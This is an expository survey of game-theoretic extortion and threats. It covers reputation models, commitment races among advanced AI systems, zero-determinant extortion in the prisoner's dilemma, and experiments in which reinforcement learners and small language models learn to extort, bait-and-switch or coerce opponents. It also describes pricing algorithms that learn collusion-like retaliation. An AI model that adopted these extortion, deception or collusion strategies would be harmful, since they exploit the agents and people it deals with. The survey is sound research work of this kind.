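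Their model also assumes that the aggressor already knows how much the victim has to lose. Hwang analysed brinkmanship by a proposer against someone with a veto and concluded that it is likely to fail. The veto holder knows that giving in once would reveal her weakness and bring worse offers, so she has a reason to resist the first time.

### Reputation

A threatener that deals with many targets can profit from punishing one of them if the others find out. Suppose it meets a new target each period, with the usual demand of 20, harm of 100 and cost of 30. As long as it has punished every refusal, new targets expect punishment and pay. If it ever lets a refusal pass, no later target pays. When someone refuses, the threatener can do nothing and earn 0 from then on, or lose 30 now and collect 20 per period starting with the next target. Punishing is better when

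20γ/(1 − γ) > 30

or γ above 0.6. At γ = 0.9 the future payments are worth 180, so the threatener gains 150 overall by carrying out a threat that loses money on the target in front of it. At γ = 0.5 they are worth only 20, and it backs down.

A reputation for carrying out threats is less valuable when some targets refuse regardless. If one in five does, the threatener averages 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 per period, and carrying out a threat to protect the reputation is worthwhile only if γ is above 0.75. If two in five do, the average is zero and the reputation is worthless.

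This arrangement fails if everyone knows which target is last. Punishing that target would deter nobody later, so the target has no reason to believe the threat. The same reasoning then applies to the target before it, and so on back to the first. Threats fail in the same way when the harm can be done only a fixed number of times. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, and Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, found that a little uncertainty about the threatener can prevent this. If targets think the threatener might be a "tough" type that always punishes, an ordinary threatener has a reason to imitate that type, at least until few targets remain.

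*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) shows how much an ordinary threatener can gain by imitating a tough one when the game has no last target. Suppose targets initially see a 1% chance that the threatener is tough. A target refuses only if it puts the overall chance of punishment at 20% or less. If punishment follows anyway, Bayes' rule multiplies the next target's belief in toughness by at least five, because a tough threatener was certain to punish and the overall chance was at most 20%. The belief rises from 1% to at least 5% after one punished refusal and to at least 25% after two, which is above the 20% threshold. So an ordinary threatener that always punishes has to do so at most twice before everyone pays. With γ = 0.9, this strategy is worth at least 105, counting both punishments. Unlike the simpler example, the argument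 doesn't assume that targets start out expecting punishment, but it does assume that they update rationally and that none of them is stubborn.

*Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) models a threatener who can also offer or demand money. In one example, a pressure group wants a favour from each of ten officials in turn. Granting it costs an official 3, so without threats the group would have to pay a bribe of 3. The group can also spend 1 to hurt an official by 1.3. If officials are sure that it will punish a refusal, they accept a bribe of 1.7. By the model's formula, the group is certain to punish the first official for refusing if the officials see at least about a one in 1,000 chance that it is tough. With five officials left, that chance has to be at least about 6%. Towards the end, punishment becomes less certain and the bribes rise.

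If the group could do more than 3 worth of harm, the bribe could become negative, meaning the officials would pay the group. Lobbying and extortion are therefore the same strategy in this model, backed by different amounts of force. Money also makes reputation useful with fewer targets. Even with only two officials, any suspicion that the group is tough lowers the price of the favour, whereas in Kreps and Wilson's model a slight suspicion does not help a threatener with few targets.

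Dal Bó and colleagues apply the model to Thomas Maloney, a Cook County judge who took bribes from defendants. The legal scholar Ian Ayres argued that Maloney had a reason to sentence non-payers harshly, because doing so would persuade later defendants to pay. Ayres criticised Judge Richard Posner's reasoning, in an earlier ruling on one of Maloney's cases, that an incentive to favour the prosecution didn't mean Maloney had acted on it. The model supports Ayres's claim about the incentive, but it can't show what Maloney did in any particular trial.

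A policy can acquire a reputation quickly if its owner copies it into thousands of negotiations. If targets share records and know that they face the same policy, they can all use a stoppage in one negotiation to predict what it will do in theirs. They learn little from a punishment if they can't tell which policy they are facing. Updating the policy also makes its past record a less reliable guide.

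Training may not produce a policy that punishes, though. If each episode contains only one target, the learner never receives the payments that punishment brings from later targets, so training will discourage punishment even if punishing would be profitable across all the copies. An owner who keeps whichever version earns the most overall might still select one that punishes.

A reputation for carrying out threats has drawbacks that these models leave out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that it may earn a threatener respect or fear, but may also make others less willing to cooperate or trade with it. The page tentatively concludes that the overall effect is usually bad for the threatener. Such a reputation is most useful when the targets have no one else to deal with.

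### When both sides commit

A player can win Slantchev's crisis game by committing only if the other side hasn't also committed. If both commit, both escalate and each gets −5. Schelling imagined a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, where a signed offer is binding but the other side learns of it only when it arrives. If the buyer commits to paying no more than $16,000 and the seller to accepting no less than $19,000 before either letter arrives, they lose a sale that both wanted.

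The danger increases when each side hurries to commit before the other. Suppose a player in the crisis game believes the other will commit soon if it hasn't already. If the player waits, it will have to back down and get −1. If x is the chance that the other has already committed, committing now gives 1 − 6x on average, which is better than −1 when x is below one third. Two players who each think the chance is one in ten will therefore both commit and get −5.

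Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worried that advanced AI systems could get into races of this kind. The argument concerns consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of whether someone's earlier malice created their present options. Such an agent gives in to a bully that has already committed, because by then giving in has better consequences. This rewards the bully for committing first and gives every such agent a reason to commit as soon as possible, perhaps before it understands the situation well. Kokotajlo described the claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, but by September 2020 considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

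One reply is that an agent gains nothing from a commitment its opponent can't see. Schelling called such a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility. The agent can no longer back down, yet it has put no pressure on the other side, so it should wait to commit until it can show its opponent the commitment. By then it may also be able to see whether the opponent has committed. When both sides can inspect each other and neither can act unobserved, this removes much of the reason to commit early.

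Making a commitment visible helps less when the other side can refuse to look. Schelling noted that someone known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because no message can deter them from committing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports a similar argument about prediction. If advanced AI systems could predict humans perfectly while remaining opaque to them, the humans might gain by committing first, since the AI systems would foresee the commitment and have to adapt to it. Under these conditions, an agent could do better by committing before it learns anything about its opponent, which makes the race to commit first dangerous.

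Fear of a collision offers some protection. In the crisis game, once x is above one third, a player does better to wait and back down. Schelling also observed that people and states have no simple, universal way to bind themselves, and that most available methods are ambiguous or unreliable. This limits how fast they can race to commit. Software could weaken this protection, because an owner can fix a policy almost instantly and let others verify it.

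*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument and narrowed the claim. Both sides would still race to commit, but the proposed solution would keep a slight conflict between their commitments from growing into a disaster.

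Another possible safeguard is to delay when commitments take effect, so that each side can see the other's and withdraw its own. The two sides might then compete over who withdraws last. Schelling saw the same difficulty in cases where a threat has failed and both sides want to undo the commitment, but they disagree about how because each way leads to a different outcome. For example, the owners of two deadlocked trading agents could end the losses by retraining either one, but each would prefer that the other did it.

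## How training against an adapting opponent produces extortion

A target may give in to a threat because it has worked out that refusing would leave it worse off, or simply because its learning rule moves it towards whatever has earned it more in the past. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a precise way to exploit the second kind of target. They showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Most researchers had assumed that no simple strategy could impose an unfair split. Press and Dyson called these strategies "zero-determinant" because their proof sets a certain determinant to zero.

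### The extortion rule

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one of Press and Dyson's extorters picks its next move at random, with odds that depend on the last round:

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Let w, x and y be the long-run shares of rounds in which both cooperate, only the extorter cooperates, and only the victim cooperates. The extorter then cooperates in a share w + x of all rounds. By the table, this share must also equal 11w/13 + x/2 + 7y/26, since every round but the first follows another one. Setting the two equal and multiplying by 26 gives

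4w + 13x = 7y

Now count what each player gains above the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Per round, the extorter gains 2w − x + 4y and the victim gains 2w + 4x − y. The extorter's gain minus three times the victim's is

−4w − 13x + 7y

which is zero by the first equation. The extorter therefore always gains three times as much as the victim. The victim's own strategy doesn't matter to this result, and Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory wouldn't help it either.

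The victim does control how large the gains are. If it cooperates at random some fraction of the time, the average scores are:

| Victim cooperates | Victim's score | Extorter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Three quarters of the time | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The victim's best response is to cooperate every time, even though the extorter then defects in four rounds out of eleven. Other probabilities give other extortion factors. At a factor of 5, a fully cooperating victim gets 1.59 and the extorter 3.94. As the factor grows, the extorter's score approaches 4.33 and the victim's approaches 1, where the victim would have no reason to cooperate. A factor of 1 is fair, and one strategy with that factor is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

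### In what sense this is a threat

The extorter is more likely to cooperate if the victim cooperated in the previous round. After a round in which the extorter itself cooperated, it cooperates again 85% of the time if the victim also cooperated, but only 50% of the time if the victim defected. After a round in which the extorter defected, it cooperates 27% of the time if the victim cooperated and never if the victim defected. The victim responds to this difference by cooperating. The victim's score of 1.91 is lower than the 3 from mutual cooperation but higher than the 1 from mutual defection, so the baseline again determines whether the extorter has made the victim worse off.

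Unlike stopping a shipment, defecting does not reduce the extorter's payoff in the round when it defects. But if the victim defects for good, the extorter loses 2.73 a round, while the victim loses 0.91. The extortion works because the extorter keeps to its rule anyway, having "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it.

A victim that suspects the extorter might change its rule has a reason to hold out, as B did when retraining could end A's stoppages. Press and Dyson compare its position to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Suppose the victim earns about 1 a round while it refuses, and expects the extorter to switch to an equal split, worth 3 a round, after n rounds. Refusing is better than giving in when

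1 + 2γⁿ > 1.91

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, this holds for n up to 15.

A victim that only adjusts its strategy to raise its own score never makes this calculation. Press and Dyson simulated such a victim, which changed its strategy in small steps, against an extorter with an extortion factor of 5. They tried ten different assumptions about which adjustments came most easily, and every run ended with the victim scoring 1.59 and the extorter 3.94. They did not prove that every path must lead to these scores.

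### Why ordinary learners end up defecting

Press and Dyson found their extortion strategy by algebra, but a reinforcement learner would have to find it by trial and error. A naive learner, which treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment, usually doesn't find it. If the opponent starts out choosing at random, cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so the learner moves towards defection. The opponent does the same. Once both defect nearly all the time, a single act of cooperation earns 0 instead of 1, so training discourages it.

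Experiments match this account. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), Lu, Willi and colleagues used a version of the game in which mutual defection gives each player −2, and two naive learners averaged −1.98. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi trained pairs of small language models to play a version in which mutual defection gives each player 1, and both models ended up averaging 1.00.

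Rewarding a learner for changes in its opponent solves this problem. A typical opponent plays an episode, updates its policy, and then plays the next. If conditional cooperation in one episode makes the opponent cooperate more in later ones, the benefit arrives after the first episode has ended, so a naive learner's training doesn't count it, as the supplier's didn't. A learning-aware agent has a horizon that covers many of the opponent's updates, so its training can credit an action for what the opponent later learns from it. Researchers call the resulting behaviour opponent shaping.

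An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), calculates how the agent's policy would change the opponent's next update. It requires knowledge of the opponent's learning rule and usually accounts for only the next update or so. Later methods remove both restrictions by letting the agent learn from experience over a longer period.

### Learning to shape an opponent

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, treats each episode as a single move in a larger game. The shaper chooses a policy for the coming episode, the two agents play, and the opponent updates its own policy in the usual way. After 100 episodes, training adjusts the shaper to raise its total reward over all of them. In the prisoner's dilemma the shaper could see both players' policies from the previous episode, but it had no model of how the opponent learned. Mutual cooperation paid −1 each, mutual defection −2 each,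 and a lone defector got 0 while its victim got −3. The shaper's average scores were:

| Opponent | Shaper | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS shaper | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The closest match to Press and Dyson's extortion came from a further test, in which Lu and colleagues built an opponent that could see the shaper's next policy and compute a near-perfect response to it. Nobody had given the shaper the formula for extortion or told it to extort, but against this opponent it learned a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. It averaged −0.71, the same score that an extorter with a factor of 3 would get in this game from a victim that always cooperated.

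The result against the naive learner is harder to classify. A player can guarantee itself at least −2 by always defecting, so a pure extorter could not push a well-adapted victim down to −2.14. The shaper played something like tit-for-tat until the opponent was cooperating, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection. The opponent learned only gradually, so it was always responding to terms the shaper had just changed. Some of the shaper's gain therefore came from a bait and switch, which is closer to deception than to a threat.

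Whether the shaper learned to exploit its opponent also depended on the training method. Lu and colleagues trained the shaper with two optimizers and reported the better result for each matchup. Against LOLA, a genetic algorithm produced the lopsided outcome in the table. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, produced scores of −1.03 for the shaper and −1.02 for LOLA, which is close to mutual cooperation, even though the shaper could have scored higher by exploiting LOLA.

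Lu and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The shaper scored 44.26 against an ordinary learner, which scored −24.62. This apparently severe exploitation need not involve a threat. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports that an agent can stop its opponent from learning in the Coin Game just by reaching every coin first. In the prisoner's dilemma, where a player has no such shortcut, all the shaping methods tested in that paper arrived at extortion-like policies.

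### Crediting an action for what the opponent learns

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) identified a flaw in how M-FOS assigns credit. A reinforcement learner normally plays a batch of games at once and updates its policy from the average across them. One action by the shaper therefore changes the update only slightly, but the updated opponent plays in every game of the next batch.

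Suppose a batch has 16 games. In one of them the shaper gives up 1 point, which changes the opponent's update so that the shaper scores 0.1 more in each of the next 16 games. The shaper loses 1 point and gains 1.6, so training should reinforce the sacrifice. A rule that follows only the game in which the sacrifice happened would count −1 + 0.1, a loss of 0.9. M-FOS produces the same error because it averages the later gains over the 16 games but counts the immediate loss in full. Meulemans and colleagues' rule, COALA-PG, weighs the loss in one game against the gains in all 16.

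The rule was tested on a prisoner's dilemma with 20 episodes of ten rounds each. The shaper was a single network that could read the history of all the episodes so far but could not see its opponent's policy. It extorted naive learners, defecting little in the early episodes and exploiting them towards the end. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned much less reward. So a long horizon does not produce extortion unless the training rule also traces the benefit back through the opponent's update.

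In a simpler version, Meulemans and colleagues calculated the effect of the opponent's learning exactly instead of estimating it from play. Even a shaper that began by always defecting learned to extort. They found that Press and Dyson's formula described the policies from 64 training runs well, but did not describe random policies well.

They also used a game in which two players pick apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Either player can "zap" the other, freezing it for five time steps. The shaper got naive opponents to do more of the cleaning and less of the zapping. Those opponents still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the other methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples. An agent can evidently be pressured into doing an unfair share of the work and still be better off than it would have been in a group that managed its shared resource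 badly.

Language models can learn to shape each other too. Garcia Segura and colleagues used two copies of a model with about two billion parameters, small by current standards. In each trial, the copies played five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every episode, while the other, the shaper, updated only after all five and could see a running count of past outcomes. The shaper earned 3.96 points a round, more than any zero-determinant extorter could get in that version of the game, and its opponent earned 0.10.

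The opponent would have earned about 1 by defecting, so cooperating was not its best response, and this too goes beyond strict extortion. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of what was left. By then the opponent may have tried defecting too rarely to learn that it would earn more. Giving a naive learner a summary of past play did not turn it into a shaper, which suggests that the longer horizon caused the shaping.

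The same pair of models played Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A crash would hurt both drivers, so going straight resembles the threats in earlier sections that would also harm the agent carrying them out. Two naive learners averaged 2.00, because in each run chance decided which one became the driver that always swerves. The shaper got 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. Early in training, the shaper almost stopped swerving, and its opponent learned to swerve instead.

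Shaping can also be cooperative. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that it scored highest under mutual cooperation, the shaper taught the naive learner to cooperate and then cooperated as well. The longer horizon lets an agent influence its opponent's learning, and the reward determines what the agent uses that ability for.

### Extortion within a single episode

The experiments so far needed an opponent that updates its weights and a shaper with a specially extended horizon. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that extortion can arise without either. Its agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round games. Each player got 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 2 and the other player −1. Weis and colleagues used two training algorithms.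 One was A2C, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly. The other, which they introduced, trains a network to predict how games will unfold and then favours the moves with the best predicted results.

The agent first trained against a wide range of simple partners. Each partner cooperated according to five randomly chosen probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent wasn't told which partner it had, so it learned to identify the partner's strategy from the first few rounds and then play the best response. This is in-context learning, in which the agent adapts during the game while its weights stay the same.

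Next, they froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by shaping the early rounds so that the frozen agent came to treat cooperating as its best response, and then taking the larger share. The prediction-based extorter earned about 0.9 a round, slightly less than the 1 each agent would get from full cooperation, but more than its victim. The A2C extorter earned about 1.25, apparently by finding a more intricate way to manipulate its particular victim.

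Weis and colleagues then trained two of these extorters against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more within a game, and the weight updates carried this change into later games. The prediction-based agents settled into cooperation. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection.

In the final experiment, each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated partners, with no label showing which was which. Under both algorithms, the learning agents ended up cooperating with each other. Partway through training, they tried to extort each other in the opening rounds before becoming more cooperative.

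Two changes to the set-up led to defection instead. In the first, Weis and colleagues removed the random partners, so the agents had no reason to learn to adapt during a game. In the second, they told each agent at the start how its simple partner would play, or that its partner was another learner. An agent with that information doesn't have to watch its partner and adjust, so there are no adjustments for its partner to shape.

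The horizon in this experiment is a single ordinary game. A threatener facing an opponent that learns in context can see its threat succeed within the same episode, so a standard algorithm can attribute the result to the threat. Large language models learn in context and train on very varied material, so they have the property that made the frozen agent exploitable. The experiment does not establish whether anyone could extort them in the same way, because it used tiny networks and a game with two moves.

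### Does mutual extortion lead to cooperation?

Weis et al. and Meulemans et al. both conclude that agents that learn to extort will learn to cooperate when they meet each other. Press and Dyson's algebra helps explain why. If two extorters with a factor of 3 never change their strategies, each one's gain has to be three times the other's. Both gains must then be zero, so the players are stuck in mutual defection. But if both keep learning, each faces an opponent that rewards it for cooperating more, so both can gradually move from defection to cooperation.

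Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents learned to cooperate only when they also trained with naive learners, which they could exploit. A group made up only of learning-aware agents never escaped mutual defection. In the mixed group, the agents first learned from the naive learners that conditional cooperation can change an opponent's behaviour, and even agents that started out always defecting learned to cooperate.

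LOLA also shows how fragile the result is. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few updates ahead but did badly when they looked 20 updates ahead. To find out why, the researchers fixed one of the resulting policies and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the new learner. The two LOLA agents had done badly together because each was still trying to extort an opponent it assumed would eventually yield.

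In the prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 or 2 points a round in a deadlock of this kind. The penalty is much larger in Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1 and the other loses 1, but if they crash, both lose 100. LOLA learned to go straight most of the time and scored 0.94 against a naive learner. Two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96, which means they crashed about 86% of the time. Two M-FOS shapers averaged −0.01. They had trained first against naive opponents, which were gradually replaced with other shapers, so they could adjust before every opponent was as unwilling to swerve as they were.

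Agents that extort each other can therefore learn to cooperate when deadlock does little harm and both have time to learn from it. If a single collision does lasting damage, they may learn too late.

### When only one side can retaliate

The prisoner's dilemma also gives both players the same power to punish, but many threats involve unequal power. The experiments above include one kind of imbalance, in which both players have the same moves but only one has the longer horizon. Extortion persisted under that imbalance. Naive learners kept losing to M-FOS and to Garcia Segura and colleagues' shaper. In Meulemans and colleagues' mixed group, the learning-aware agents cooperated with each other but still extorted the naive ones.

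These prisoner's dilemma experiments don't test what happens when the game itself is imbalanced. Suppose agent A can delete agent B's files, while B can do nothing to A except refuse to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, an extorter makes concessions because its opponent's policy makes them profitable. B can withhold only the payment, so A can learn from B only that some demands go unpaid. If B is a naive learner that pays whenever paying is the smaller loss, it won't refuse any demand below the value of its files. The mechanism then gives no reason to expect A's demands to become fair, and they should rise until B is nearly indifferent between paying and losing its files.

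B's remaining defence is to be a worse pupil, and *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" players that take this approach.

### Extortion in tournaments and populations

An agent may also have to deal with many different opponents. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, ran a tournament with 204 strategies, including the factor-3 extorter. They counted a match as a win for whichever player scored more in it. A selection of the results:

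| Strategy | Matches won | Points per round | Rank by points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer | 23% | 2.94 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 2.64 | 69 |
| Factor-3 extorter | 86% | 1.81 | 202 |
| Always defect | 93% | 1.81 | 203 |

The extorter outscored nearly every opponent in their individual matches but finished third from last overall. In 69% of its rounds, both players defected. Its match with tit-for-tat shows how this happens. Over a long match, tit-for-tat keeps the two scores equal, while the extorter keeps its own gain at three times its opponent's. Both can hold only if neither player gains anything. The extorter does well against opponents that adapt to it or cooperate whatever it does, but many of its opponents did neither.

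The highest-scoring strategies were more selective, cooperating with one another but behaving extortionately towards many of the low-ranking strategies. Earlier researchers had used automated training to produce them, aiming only for a high total score, so here too extortion emerged without anyone specifying it. Knight and colleagues detected it by estimating each strategy's four probabilities from its moves and measuring how closely those probabilities matched Press and Dyson's formula. The same technique could help find extortion in the logs of a trained network, whose rule nobody can read directly.

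The choice of reward affects which strategy an agent has reason to learn. An agent trained to finish ahead of its opponent would have good reason to copy the extorter or to defect constantly, while one trained for total points would do better to extort only those who give in. Rewards for winning may affect people in a similar way. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that human extorters are harder to discipline when coming out ahead earns a bonus.

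Evolution puts a further limit on extortion, because successful extorters multiply and begin to meet each other. Suppose a population contains only factor-3 extorters and players that always cooperate, and all of them meet at random. An extorter gets 3.73 from a cooperator but 1 from another extorter. A cooperator gets 3 from its own kind and 1.91 from an extorter. If e is the share of extorters, they do better than cooperators when

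3.73(1 − e) + e > 3(1 − e) + 1.91e

or e below about 0.44. Beyond that point, extorting no longer pays. Adding players that retaliate would lower the limit.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, concluded that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable. Extorters could avoid hurting each other if they recognized one another, but Adami and Hintze expected opponents to evolve ways around this, making the advantage short-lived. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in an earlier version of the tournament paper, simulated a population in which strategies spread in proportion to their success. Only high scorers survived, and just 39 strategies kept a share above 1%. Many of those survivors extort weak players, so evolution in this simulation removed indiscriminate extortion but not selective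 extortion.

Human opponents can be exploited. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games in which people played computer programs that used either an extortion strategy or a generous zero-determinant strategy. In long games where people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and once people had learned the game they cooperated about equally with both. More than half of the extorters averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. Knowing that the opponent is a program may weaken the case for refusing to cooperate, since refusal seems less likely to change a fixed rule than another person's mind.

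## Punishment and coercion by pricing algorithms

Two sellers of similar products face something close to an iterated prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the other. Many sellers now let software set their prices. In 2015, more than a third of the vendors of 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon already did.

In the version of the game most researchers use, both sellers set prices simultaneously each period, and both can see past prices. With typical settings, each unit costs 1 to make. If both charge about 1.47, neither can gain in a single period by changing its own price, and each earns 0.22. This price is the competitive benchmark, and economists call any higher price supra-competitive. Joint profit is greatest when both charge about 1.92, and each then earns 0.34. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.66 while the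 other stays at 1.92 earns 0.41 and leaves the other with 0.20. When the game repeats, the other seller can respond with cuts of its own, and the prospect of this may keep both prices high.

### Learning to punish a price cut

The first clear demonstration that software can learn such a response came from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their agents used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. Each agent had 15 prices to choose from and remembered only the two prices charged in the previous period. Its table therefore had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, one for each price it could charge after each pair of earlier prices. After every period the agent updated the one entry it had just used:

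new value = 0.85 × old value + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best value available next period)

The 0.95 is the discount factor. The last term gradually lowers the value of a price cut when low profits follow it.

The agents chose prices at random at first, and the share of random choices fell to about 2% after a million periods. Each pair played until neither agent's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods. They had no instruction to collude and could communicate only through their prices. On average they ended up with 85% of the extra profit that full collusion would have added to competitive profits. With three sellers the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

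Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high simply because the agents had failed to discover undercutting. They forced one agent to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would maximize its profit in that period, and then let both agents follow their learned policies. The other agent cut its price in response. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it typically dropped to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the agent that was forced to cut its price earned less discounted profit than if it had left its price alone.

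Two further results suggest that retaliation matters. Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which gave the agents less reason to avoid future retaliation. The agents then kept only 16% of the extra profit from collusion, and 12% could have come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest one available. Agents with no memory of past prices can't retaliate, and they also did little better than the competitive level.

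### How well the finding has held up

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of the same kind of agent and found the same drop and recovery. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. They then froze the policies and ran tests, and the results make the response look much less like deliberate punishment.

One test forced an agent to raise its price, which benefits the other seller. The other seller cut its price anyway in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same thing. A rule that punishes every departure from the agreed prices would also produce these cuts, so the result doesn't rule out a threat, but punishing price increases is an odd way to discourage undercutting.

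Another test calculated the best possible reply to each agent's fixed policy. A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy usually lost money, but a longer plan that took the other agent's reactions into account raised profit by 17.5% on average. The size of this gain is partly due to the training schedule, as the average was 10.4% in five pairs trained until their policies had stabilised, as Calvano and colleagues had done. The calculation also assumes that the other agent never changes its policy. Even so, a target that could plan ahead would have reason to refuse to comply.

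Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that in nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting point. They concluded that the agents return to their old prices after a disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the agents had learned to resume cooperation. They also argued against a purely mechanical explanation, because after a small price cut both agents dropped their prices below the level of the cut before recovering. This makes sense as punishment and is harder to explain as a system settling back to rest. But a system can settle by an indirect route, so the drop doesn't rule out a mechanical explanation.

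Whatever the response is, an agent can't readily use it on a new target. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs and didn't let them learn further, the gap between prices and the competitive level shrank by 80%. Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried this but let the agents keep learning. The agents' extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the collusive amount, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

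It is also unclear why these agents did not settle on competitive prices, since naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma usually end in mutual defection. Part of the answer may be that Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it charged. Once random exploration has died away, a Q-learner has little chance to find out that a different strategy would earn more. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Asker and colleagues in which short-sighted agents also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, and prices fell to the competitive level.

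More modern algorithms also give mixed results. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to choose from a continuous range of prices. It reached high prices in about 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly, and gained about 30% of the extra profit from collusion. Retaliation made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36% of tests, although when a cut was profitable, the gain was usually tiny. In one run that Frick examined closely, prices gradually returned to a high level after small cuts, but larger cuts left both sellers near the competitive price. This response was more selective than that of most Q-learning pairs. The PPO algorithm reached more than 80% of the collusive gain in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what the other seller did.

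The evidence therefore supports the claim that some pairs of pricing agents learn responses that make a simple price cut unprofitable. It does not show that each agent learns a threat that would work on a different or more capable opponent.

### How a faster seller can coerce a slower one

In those experiments both sellers could act equally fast. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analysed a market where only one can react quickly. Both sellers set a price at the start of each period. The slow seller has to keep its price until the next period, but the fast seller can change its own after seeing the slow seller's. The parameter α is the share of the period left when the fast seller changes its price. If the fast seller can reprice every 15 minutes and the slow seller every hour, α is 3/4.

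A second parameter, γ, is the probability that the fast seller's pricing rule stays in force from one period to the next. (In earlier sections γ was the discount factor.) The fast seller cares about future profit, but the slow seller maximises only its profit in the current period. This rules out ordinary collusion, which works only if both sellers give weight to the future.

The fast seller chooses a target price for itself and one for the slow seller. It charges its own target as long as the slow seller charges its target, and otherwise switches to the price that earns it the most given what the slow seller charges.

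In Brown and MacKay's numerical example, production costs nothing and each seller sells

1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × the other seller's price

The competitive price is 1 and the collusive price is 2. The table compares these with what happens when the fast seller has an instant reaction, full commitment to its rule, or both:

| Situation | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's profit | Slow seller's profit |
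|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Speed and commitment | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Full collusion | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fast seller's speed makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose the slow seller cuts its price from 2.15 to 1.31, its best price if the fast seller stayed at 1.93. If the fast seller couldn't react until the next period, the cut would raise the slow seller's profit from 0.76 to 1.29. If the fast seller reacts at once, it drops its price to 1.10, and the slow seller earns only 0.75. No other cut would earn the slow seller more than 0.76, so it has no reason to change its price.

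If α were one half, the same cut would earn the slow seller about 1.02, so it would lower its price. The fast seller would then have to choose a less demanding target. For instance, holding both prices at the collusive level of 2 works only if α is above about 0.57.

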